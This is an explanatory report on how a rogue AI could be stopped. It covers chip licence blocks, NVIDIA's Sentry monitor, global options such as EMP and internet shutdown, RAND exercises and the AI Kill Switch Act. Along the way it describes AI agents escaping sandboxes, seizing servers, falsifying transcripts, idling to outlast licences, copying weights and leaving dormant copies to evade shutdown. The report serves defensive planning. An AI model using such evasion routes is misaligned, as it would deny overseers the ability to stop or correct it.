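The essential logic can be almost anything the chip needs to work, such as part of the circuitry for addition or a junction that sends data one way or another. Halting a single junction would make the chip's results wrong, so the chip doesn't need a master switch.

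The nonce stops owners from using a licence twice. A licence works only with the nonce it was signed for, and the block will have a new nonce by the time an owner tries to reuse the licence. With Petrie's 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25, even if authorisers have already signed 36 trillion licences, as he assumes. (His footnote calculates that total from a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, which gives only 3.6 trillion licences. The larger figure would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, and the risk is negligible either way.) The chip also holds no secret to steal, because it checks signatures with a public key, which cannot be used to make them.

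Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so after a power cut a server with these chips would need new licences before it could run a model again. Responders who briefly cut the power between the backup batteries and the chips would not have to keep it off. Legitimate data centres would also have to wait for new licences after a blackout.

Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In each block, the circuit that checks signatures would use about 36,000 transistors (roughly 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each), leaving only about 4,000 for everything else.

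Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a small cryptographic circuit against eavesdropping and deliberate faults takes considerable extra space. The doubt seems justified, but the design is still feasible. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of the chip, and a manufacturer willing to give up only 0.5% could still fit 2,000.

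### Why thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than one

Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once, because they would have to get past every block without damaging the working circuits beside it. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of safely disabling any one block, the chance of disabling 10,000 in a row would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Success would unlock only one chip, and Petrie's goal is to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more.

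Like the earlier calculation about hidden copies, this one assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. That is roughly true of attacks on one block at a time, such as physically altering circuits or disturbing them while they run. But a design flaw shared by all the blocks, a weakness someone secretly added during manufacture, or a stolen signing key could defeat every block at once.

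Petrie's remedy is to mix several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use different cryptography, and some would take their nonces from a stored counter instead of a random-number generator. Others would use no cryptography. Instead, the block and the authoriser would share a 10,000-bit secret, and the nonce would specify which 50 of those bits a valid licence must contain. After five years and about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. Petrie calculates that guessing the missing part of a licence would still take about a year, because the block would delay each attempt by a second.

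Ansari describes an alternative called FlexHEG, in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that goes in or out. Engineers could protect a single enclosure more thoroughly than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker would only have to defeat that enclosure. Passing all the chip's traffic through another processor might also slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

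All these designs are meant to stop a human attacker who owns the chip. Petrie's main example is a secret project with a billion dollars and expertise in hardware. Ansari also considers states, and concludes that they could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory but could not economically alter thousands, so sabotage during manufacture is the greater danger. A rogue AI without human helpers is in a weaker position than either because it cannot open a chip. It could look for a mistake in the chip's logic, but it would probably do better to find chips that already have licences.

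### How long a chip runs after its last licence

Suppose a block handles a billion operations a second when its chip runs at full speed, and each licence covers 86.4 trillion operations, or one day at that speed. Just after the block receives a licence, the authoriser learns of a rogue AI on the chip and refuses to sign any more licences. If the AI keeps the chip running at full speed, the block halts 24 hours later. At half speed it halts after 48 hours, and at a tenth of full speed after ten days.

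The slower chip lasts longer because the block counts operations, not hours. It does no extra work in that time, so the licence firmly limits how much the AI can do but not when it stops. An agent would gain little by slowing down in the middle of an attack, but it could gain a great deal if it were trying to outlast the emergency, because a nearly idle chip might keep some of its allowance for months as long as its power stayed on.

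The authoriser could deal with this by also making each allowance expire at a fixed time. O'Gara and colleagues include wall-clock time among the things a meter could record. The chip would then need a clock that nobody could slow or stop, which would be one more part to protect. Petrie's firmware design compromises by counting clock cycles, which pass whether or not the chip is doing useful work, but somebody who could slow the clock could make the licence last longer.

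A large model would usually stop sooner than a single chip, because it needs all its chips at once. For example, the trillion-parameter model runs on 13 accelerators, each of which might renew its licence daily at a different, random time. If renewals stopped, a typical chip would have 12 hours of full-speed work left, but the first of the 13 would run out after about 1.7 hours on average. The AI could carry on if it replaced that chip or switched to a smaller model.

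Petrie suggests that each licence cover several days of work, so that a data centre can keep running if the network that delivers its licences fails. But a larger licence also lets a hidden AI run for longer. With 30-day licences, the AI in the example could run for a month at full speed or 300 days at a tenth of it. With one-hour licences it would stop much sooner, but a two-hour network fault could halt every AI data centre that depended on the connection. Control Room has the same problem on a scale of seconds. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work a licence should cover.

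Withholding a licence gives an AI less warning than a visible shutdown, because nothing changes on the chip until a renewal fails to arrive. But even a day is ample time to copy the weights elsewhere over a fast link, so responders who know which connection to block should still block it before withholding the licence.

### Licences on a storage drive

Licences can be delivered without a network. Petrie suggests satellite links as a backup, or "physical transport of storage devices". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes chips that check their licences offline and receive new ones whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. Offline checks and physical delivery would let regulators license data centres that stay off the internet for security, without opening a connection through which an AI inside could escape.

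The firmware design needs only a one-way delivery. The regulator can prepare licences in advance for a list of chip identity numbers, and someone can bring them to the site on a drive. Petrie's later design needs a round trip, because the authoriser needs each block's nonce before it can sign a licence. Staff would copy the nonces onto a drive, take them to the authoriser and bring back the licences. The blocks would have to store their nonces until the licences arrived, so a power failure before then might force staff to start again.

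The drive could be an ordinary one. A 128-bit nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes, and a site with 100,000 such chips would produce 16 gigabytes. If each signature takes 64 bytes, the site's licences would come to 64 gigabytes. But daily trips to a remote site would be expensive, so isolated data centres would probably get longer licences than connected ones. An AI hidden in an isolated data centre would then have longer to run after the authoriser decided to stop it.

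Security staff might also object to sending random-looking numbers out of a building they have deliberately isolated, and Petrie acknowledges that secret data could leave disguised as nonces. He estimates that about 10 kilobytes of nonces would be needed, which is enough to hold stolen passwords but far too little for a frontier model's weights.

### The hidden AI on a properly licensed chip

A security block checks whether its chip has permission to run, not what the chip is running. An AI that broke into a paying customer's servers would use the customer's licences, and the chips would keep working until the authoriser withheld those licences. If the models behind the July attack had been running on accelerators in the rented environment their agents took over, licences would not have stopped them.

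With this design, shutdown does not depend on a command reaching the machine and being obeyed there. However, responders still have to find and recognise the AI, or stop every chip it might be using.

Suppose ten copies of the trillion-parameter model are running on 130 chips among a million licensed ones. If responders have no idea where the copies are, the authoriser has to withhold licences from all million chips, which stops about 7,700 other chips for every one that the AI is using. If responders can narrow the search to a group of 50,000 chips, the ratio falls to about 380 to one. Petrie's 2024 paper describes a broad stop of this kind, in which regulators delay licences generally after discovering that a frontier system has very dangerous capabilities. This would be extraordinarily disruptive, but unlike any other switch discussed so far, it would allow one decision to eventually stop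 every covered chip, including those in buildings that nobody had found.

Unlike a power cut, a broad stop would spare computers that aren't used for AI, since ordinary processors, disks and cooling would keep running. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A hospital that used AI to read scans would keep its records but lose that service.

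The authoriser could also slow the chips instead of stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic for many threats because it disrupts other work. Ansari mentions a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. That would make smuggled chips almost worthless, but it would not switch off a rogue AI. An AI that generated 100 tokens a second would still generate one token a second, or 86,400 a day, enough for several hundred actions of 100 tokens each.

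If the authoriser knew where chips were, it could stop those in one region by withholding authorisation and leave the rest running, though it still would not know which chips the AI was using. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests requiring new chips to prove their location in order to work. A chip could do this by answering a coded question from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

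The more direct solution is to license the work as well as the chip. Petrie suggests that future blocks might permit computation only for specific weights or approved tasks, but he leaves this to future work and gives no circuit for it. Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report, gave Wired the similar example of a chip that would run a model only after the model had passed a safety test. A list of approved weights would work better than a list of dangerous ones against an AI that altered its weights to avoid recognition, because the altered weights would not match any approved model. The list would not stop an approved model that misbehaved. Training would also need different rules, because it constantly changes a model's weights.

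### How long the change would take

In his taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari rates off-switches inside chips as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, from July 2026, repeats the assessment that enforcement methods are still mostly policy proposals rather than circuits that someone could build.

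Ansari takes his timetable from the CNAS report, which estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that sufficiently wide use would take another four years. If a manufacturer began work in January 2027, the switches would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. The timetable is long partly because a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate owners from using their chips, and a manufacturer can't repair wiring with an update.

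*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the chips people already own would stay in service. Their share of total computing power would shrink, however, as new chips arrived. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips is doubling every 10 months. At that rate, it would grow about twelvefold in three years (2^3.6 ≈ 12). If every new chip had an off-switch from the first day and nobody retired an old one, the old chips would provide about 8% of the total after three years.

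That is the optimistic case, and small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Doubling time | New computing power with an off-switch | Total without one after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | All of it | 8% |
| 10 months | 90% | 17% |
| 20 months | All of it | 29% |
| 10 months | Half | 54% |

The three years start only when the new chips go on sale, so development time is extra. Retiring old chips would lower the figures somewhat. Any manufacturer that left out the switch would raise them, and the estimate covers only NVIDIA. A rule covering every manufacturer would be easier to enforce while only a few companies can make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this may not last. Governments would also have to agree on who held the signing keys.

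That 8% still represents every AI chip in use on the day the switches arrived, all still working. Ten copies of the trillion-parameter model need only 130 of these chips, and an AI that knew about the licences would have reason to prefer them. New off-switches could therefore limit how far a rogue AI spread long before they could eliminate it. Once most computing power was licensed, investigators could also concentrate their search on the rest. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments start identifying stockpiles of existing chips and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres, where chips are easier to track.

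Petrie's firmware update is the only one of these designs that could add a switch to existing chips. Their owners would have to install the update, and he proposes making installation a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Smugglers would have little reason to comply. For everyone else, a switch with weak security on existing chips might be more useful in the next few years than one with strong security on chips that nobody has designed.

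### What NVIDIA's Sentry does

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines a software sandbox called OpenShell with a monitoring system called Sentry (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry cuts a misbehaving agent off from its model. It does not switch off an accelerator, despite headlines about a hardware kill switch, and it has no licences or usage allowances.

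Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent runs on an ordinary processor, and its only path to the model goes through the BlueField-4. According to a second post, which NVIDIA (2026) published on 21 October, Sentry decrypts the agent's requests and checks them against a set of rules. It also examines the memory of the agent's sandbox from outside, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's reports of its own activity. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block its access or isolate it, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA.

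A monitor on separate hardware is an improvement on one that shares a computer with the agent. If NVIDIA's separation works as described, an agent that escaped its sandbox and gained administrator rights over the server, as agents did in the July incident, would still not control the BlueField-4. As with Control Room, recognising bad behaviour matters more than cutting the agent off quickly. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German report by Hardwareluxx, says it is unclear whether the system can reliably detect everything an agent should not do, and that much depends on how well the operator writes the rules.

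Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net, not a universal off-switch. The data centre's operator decides what Sentry allows, so an outside authority cannot use it to stop an AI if the operator is unwilling or has been deceived. If an AI copied its weights to a server without a BlueField-4, Sentry also could not disconnect that copy.

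## What could stop an AI that has already spread across the world?

Apart from chip licences, every method described so far requires finding the AI first. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three more drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and programs that spread from machine to machine and fight the AI. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

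No AI is known to have spread like this, and nobody has tried any of the three measures against one. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, considers a much harder case than shutting down one building. He assumes that the AI is running in many countries or soon will be, and that officials have already judged it an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. The AI might control physical machinery and need no human maintenance.

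He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to individual data centres and trying to deter the AI or talk it out of its plans. He also leaves out missile strikes on power stations and computing sites, and microwave weapons, which damage electronics from a distance, because at first look both seemed hard to scale up to the whole world.

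These limits make his findings gloomier than they might otherwise be, since measures prepared jointly by several governments could work better. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether such drastic options would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

### Electromagnetic pulse

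When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its radiation knocks electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of those electrons, and they give off an electromagnetic pulse that can reach the ground across a whole region.

The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and is the most dangerous to electronics. It creates a voltage in any metal it crosses, much as a radio signal does in an aerial. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a piece of metal one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, which can destroy a small component. Longer wires collect more energy, so equipment on long cables is at greater risk. A more powerful bomb adds little to this effect, because the field levels off near 50,000 volts per metre.

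Buildings weaken the pulse before it reaches the equipment inside. According to Vermeer, a building with metal siding and no windows would cut the field to a tenth, so the same centimetre of metal would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry block less, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have protection against static electricity, which may save them from the pulse. Vermeer suspects that large data centres are among the better-shielded buildings. If so, the pulse might ruin many office computers but leave the accelerators in data centres working.

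A later, slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can damage the grid. This could cut off the AI's electricity even if its chips survived. But data centres have batteries and generators, so the AI might still have power for days after the surrounding cities lost theirs.

The United States saw some of these effects in 1962, when it exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. The test is a poor guide to how today's electronics would fare, because they are more delicate but often better protected.

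An explosion higher up reaches more ground but produces a weaker field. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce more than 75% of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions:

150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150

The explosions could not all go off together, because the air needs time to recover before another one can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long that takes, and the AI could react in the meantime.

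Vermeer sets out four assumptions, all of which would have to be true for the plan to make sense:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to humanity's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would be unlikely to respond with a massive attack of their own.

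Nobody can check the first without setting off a pulse. The third could fail if the AI had shielded robots or backup systems and recovered while people were still without power or telephones. The fourth is the most alarming, because the operation would look like the start of a nuclear war. Warning other governments might reduce the danger, but it would take time, and they might object to having their infrastructure destroyed.

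A nuclear weapon would also be unnecessary if officials knew which sites the AI was using, because they could cut the power to those sites. If they didn't know, they would need far more explosions and would have to hope they had picked the right tenth of the land. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack, and his doubts seem well founded.

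### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer looks at three things it depends on: routing, domain names and physical connections.

**Routing.** The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and routers use those announcements to choose a path for each message. If all the large companies that form the internet's backbone withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are probably outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. Monitoring systems elsewhere might also treat the change as a fault and reverse it automatically. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might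 get around the shutdown by setting up new routes through smaller networks and machines it controlled.

The domain name system, or DNS, starts from 13 root servers, which direct other computers to the right place to look up each kind of name. Twelve organisations run them, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the twelve are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers DNS the easier target.

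Turning off the root servers would not cut any connections, though. Many computers keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The AI could also do without names, because computers find one another by numerical address. If there were a thousand copies of an AI, each could store the addresses of all the others in about four kilobytes. Vermeer writes that "DNS is a solution to a human problem". Losing it would hinder people trying to reach a hospital's website much more than it would hinder the AI.

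Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the entire internet in any useful time would be impossible. Even an attempt would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Networks exchange traffic in more than 1,000 buildings called internet exchange points. Undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents, and more than 600 of them are active or planned.

Targeting the busiest connections would be more realistic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The remaining traffic could still use satellites, smaller exchanges, networks within each country and large companies' private links.

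### How much would a partial shutdown help?

Gruetzemacher points out that even a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI, although he expects the AI would probably keep spreading. Rough arithmetic suggests that a slower internet would hinder copying much more than coordination.

A shutdown might leave two sites with a connection of only 10 megabits a second, about the speed of slow home broadband. Sending the 1,000-gigabyte weights of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would then take a little over nine days, compared with 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. But the same connection could carry more than 1,000 short messages a second. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged about 70,000 messages and files in five days, so copies of an AI could still plan together over a slow connection.

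A nine-day delay is useful if responders can use it to search data centres, but they would have to search without normal internet access. They could not run a remote clean-up like the FBI's operation against PlugX. Banks, emergency services and the control systems of factories and power networks also use the internet, so shutting it down would harm people from the first hour.

It would also leave existing copies running. Vermeer says that each of the three methods would only hinder or contain the AI, and that people would still need another way to eradicate it.

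Shutting down the internet would be more effective if chips one day needed licences delivered online, because copies of the AI running on those chips would stop when the licences expired.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other programs. The first kind is digital vermin, an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto any computer they could enter and use up its processing power on pointless calculations. That would leave the rogue AI with less computing power.

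Network shutdowns are unreliable partly because they depend on finding and recognising the AI. Vermin programs would not have to do either, because they would use up computing resources on every machine they reached. However, they would cause serious harm by doing the same to computers in hospitals and banks. They would also have to enter machines that the AI was defending, since filling home computers would do little to a frontier model.

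Vermin programs might be better at keeping the AI off new machines than at removing it from machines it already runs on. The trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 of the 1,040 gigabytes of memory on its 13 accelerators, so it would not fit if vermin were already using more than 40 gigabytes. But an ordinary program cannot take memory that another program is using, so vermin that arrived after the model would need administrator rights to force it out.

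The second kind, hunter/killer AI, would enter machines running the rogue AI and remove it. This is closer to what people want from an off-switch, because it would erase the AI and, if it worked properly, leave the owner's other programs alone.

In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a crude forerunner of a program that could spread across networks to remove an AI. Welchia was a worm that entered Windows computers, partly through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It also sent out so much traffic looking for more computers that it slowed or disrupted many networks, including some of the US Navy's. Its maker had set it to expire at the start of 2004.

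Blaster was a fixed program that did not defend itself, but a hunter/killer AI would face an opponent that could change its methods, so it would need to plan and adapt as well. The main problem with the idea is that people would want to limit what the hunter could do, in case it also went out of control, and those limits might leave it too weak to beat an opponent that had none. Vermeer thinks strength and human control may be mutually exclusive here. A second AI could supervise the hunter, but the restrictions it imposed might weaken the hunter in the same way.

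People could lose control of an AI built to hunt a rogue AI if it began to side with its target. There was a hint of this when METR used AI assistants to read the July agents' transcripts, and the assistants too readily took on those agents' point of view. This is a good reason not to base the hunter on the same model as the rogue AI, though that alone would not guarantee its loyalty.

Computing power might be the hunter's one big advantage. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal or rent machines in small lots. Vermeer suggests that this could make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable. This argument is reasonable at the start of an outbreak, but weaker if the rogue AI has already taken over large data centres.

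An off-switch for digital vermin poses a similar problem. Vermeer would ideally include one so that people could remove the vermin after the crisis, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first. Leaving it out might be defensible if humanity's survival were at stake, but it would mean releasing a program that spreads by itself with no reliable way to recall it.

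### Which measure would come first?

Vermeer recommends treating the options as layers. In his example, officials would first send tool AI, his term for narrow AI programs such as vermin and hunters, to attack the rogue AI. They would then restrict the internet to limit the rogue AI's ability to spread and coordinate, and use an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. He warns that all of these together might not be enough.

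Gruetzemacher divides a response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and threat neutralization, which removes it. Containment targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power that the AI needs to survive. Hunters and vermin cannot cut these off immediately, so he thinks they would be more useful after other measures have contained the AI.

If the internet stays on, the AI can send copies elsewhere while the hunters are looking for it, but if the internet is shut off first, the hunters cannot easily reach other machines. One compromise would be to disconnect regions from each other, leave the connections within each region running, and clean one region at a time. Technicians could also carry the hunters to isolated data centres on a drive, or start the machines there from a trusted disc. No one has published a test of any of these combinations.

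Gruetzemacher also sorts measures against a hostile AI into three classes according to how much they disrupt:

| Class | Examples | Damage from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, up to a whole data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shutting down clusters of computers or parts of the network, with help from other countries | Severe, including to the economy and supply chains |
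| 2 | Shutting down power and production across a wide area | Catastrophic, probably affecting food, water and medical care for billions of people |

(Gruetzemacher's paper puts AI tools in class 0 in one list but in class 1 in a footnote.) The classes describe a response that officials choose to escalate. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for class 2, because a false alarm would cause a catastrophe.

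As a rule of thumb, Vermeer suggests using a type of measure once the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measure would do. This rule doesn't account for the chance that the measure will fail. Suppose an internet shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the AI and has a one-in-five chance of preventing the AI's harm. On average, it is worth trying only if officials are more than 50% sure that the threat is real. With a one-in-20 chance of success, it would on average do more harm than good even if they were certain. Since Vermeer considers all the existing options unreliable, officials would need very strong evidence before using the most destructive ones.

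They would also need to know when to end the shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that leaves dormant copies behind and restarts them once it detects that the emergency measures are ending. It could split a dormant copy among many home computers, each storing part of the weights. Ending the shutdown too soon would lose most of its benefit, while every extra week would add to the shortages.

Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, although AI tools seem more promising than the others. Countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice is unlikely to succeed. Preventing such a crisis matters most, because there may be no good way to end one.

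### Who is behind the attack?

Officials in a real crisis might not know at first that they were dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a set of four RAND exercises on this problem. RAND ran them over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

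In the first part, a cyberattack struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came from around the world. The players did not know who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

- **China.** They would regard the attack as an act of war and prepare to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
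- **Terrorists.** They would assemble a broad international coalition and would want China to join it.
- **A rogue AI.** They would need to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

A government could not easily prepare to confront China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. If it guessed wrong about the source of an AI-enabled cyberattack, it could lose the partner it most needed or be unprepared for a real attack. Players in all four exercises wanted a faster way to identify the source.

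They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Vermeer's global measures would not qualify, because an electromagnetic pulse over other countries would be a disastrous response to a terrorist attack.

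In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and started taking over factories. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure how to carry any of them out. They wanted to shut down particular groups of machines without shutting down everything, and some suggested that the switches would have to be built into the hardware in case an attacker had compromised the software. Players in one exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications too, so the government would need a separate, trusted channel. All four groups saw the value of setting up a back channel with China beforehand.

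Two-hour exercises with invited players cannot show what a real government would do. They also made attribution easier than it might be, because the organisers told the players what was behind the attack after a simulated week. In a real attack, the AI might leave false evidence pointing to a rival country. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack to its own agents.

### Physical limits prepared in advance

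Gruetzemacher mainly proposes acting before such a crisis begins to make it easier to survive. He distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely hard to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse. A response plan can't help with the second kind, but some of these losses could become reversible if the machines a rogue AI would need already had limits built into them.

He argues that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system", meaning an AI far more capable than people. Safeguards could instead rely on things it cannot change. Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the underlying argument in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would remain subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, it could not use a network to close a breaker that only a person's hand can move. The aim is to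 leave it only with methods that carry a substantial risk of failure or discovery, such as persuading a guard.

One of Gruetzemacher's two examples of what people could build in advance is a requirement that autonomous robots get regular cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. Hardware or firmware would enforce the requirement so that ordinary software could not override it. This would be a dead man's switch, like the chip licences in the last section. If the robots in the RAND scenario had needed permission every day, officials could have stopped them all within a day by withholding it, without working out which ones the AI controlled. This would also have stopped the useful robots, unless officials could tell them apart from the ones the AI controlled.

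The second example is a manual shutdown for every large power station and distribution system, which nobody could bypass through a computer. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person. An AI that had taken over the control software could not keep the power on or turn it back on by itself. Data centres' own generators would need the same controls.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum post replying to the RAND research, contrasts this approach with the older idea of confining an AI where it is made. The safeguards would have to stop the AI when it tried to do harm. If that worked, they would also protect people from a criminal, a hostile state or a company using an obedient AI to seize power, and reduce the danger from models that anyone can download. This is a strong reason to want them, but the safeguards would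 have to protect a great deal. An AI kept out of power stations might still do enormous harm through a poorly secured biology laboratory. Gruetzemacher accepts that physical limits would not be enough and suggests monitoring bioengineering equipment as well.

Gruetzemacher calls these measures "politically tractable" because they don't require a pause in AI development. That seems optimistic for measures that involve every robot and large power station. Nobody has listed all the safeguards that would be needed, and he is unsure which organisation could manage the work. He also concedes that many of them may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely. However, governments could start with the systems that would be most dangerous in the wrong hands. A manual switch at a power station would also be useful against human attackers.

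The other half of Gruetzemacher's proposal is to prepare society for the shutdowns. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people can get through it. A believable threat of shutdown might also deter an AI that weighed the risks of a takeover, though that depends on how the AI reasons. Gruetzemacher would start with food, followed by medical supplies and backup power. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says that no country has acted on their findings.

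## Who could order a shutdown, and who would hold the keys?

US federal law does not require AI companies to keep a working off-switch. When the government wanted Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used an export law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called that awkward (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, have since proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order such a shutdown. A rival bill would leave the decision with the companies. Chip licences would give the power to whoever holds the keys that sign them, which could be a company, a government or several governments together.

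### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) applies to a company that runs an advanced AI system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

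These limits leave out almost every business that uses AI, probably including the mid-sized company in the Brown University scenario, which altered a licensed model and lost control of it. Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, so coverage could grow.

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Under the Act's text, the department would only have to consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing the system's computing power or disabling one capability, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists them as requirements. Whether a company must be able to turn off only a model's hacking skills, for example, would depend on rules that nobody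 has written.

The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but these could appear three months after the rules they relate to. For a while, companies might have a legal duty to maintain a switch without any agreed test of whether it works.

In an emergency, the secretary of homeland security would give the order through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry it out. According to Anadolu Agency, officials would get no direct access to the company's servers but could inspect them afterwards to check that it had obeyed.

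The company would also have to preserve the model's weights. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, but keeping them makes it possible to restart the model. The bill sets no test for when an order should end.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to stay shut down in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The shutdown would therefore come before any court review, whereas the Brown researchers expect that officials who wanted to cut power would probably have to persuade a judge first.

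A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company at the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than stopping. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which is probably the stronger threat.

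### What would trigger an order

The secretary could give an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of these would be enough:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- Unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
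- A loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The bipartisan bill's text would allow a shutdown order if an AI hid a single action from a monitor, even if nobody was harmed. This is much broader than the description in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, which says the power is for cases where a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The small, clumsy false entries that METR found in the July agents' transcripts might have counted if they had happened in ordinary use. The main protection against an absurd shutdown is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

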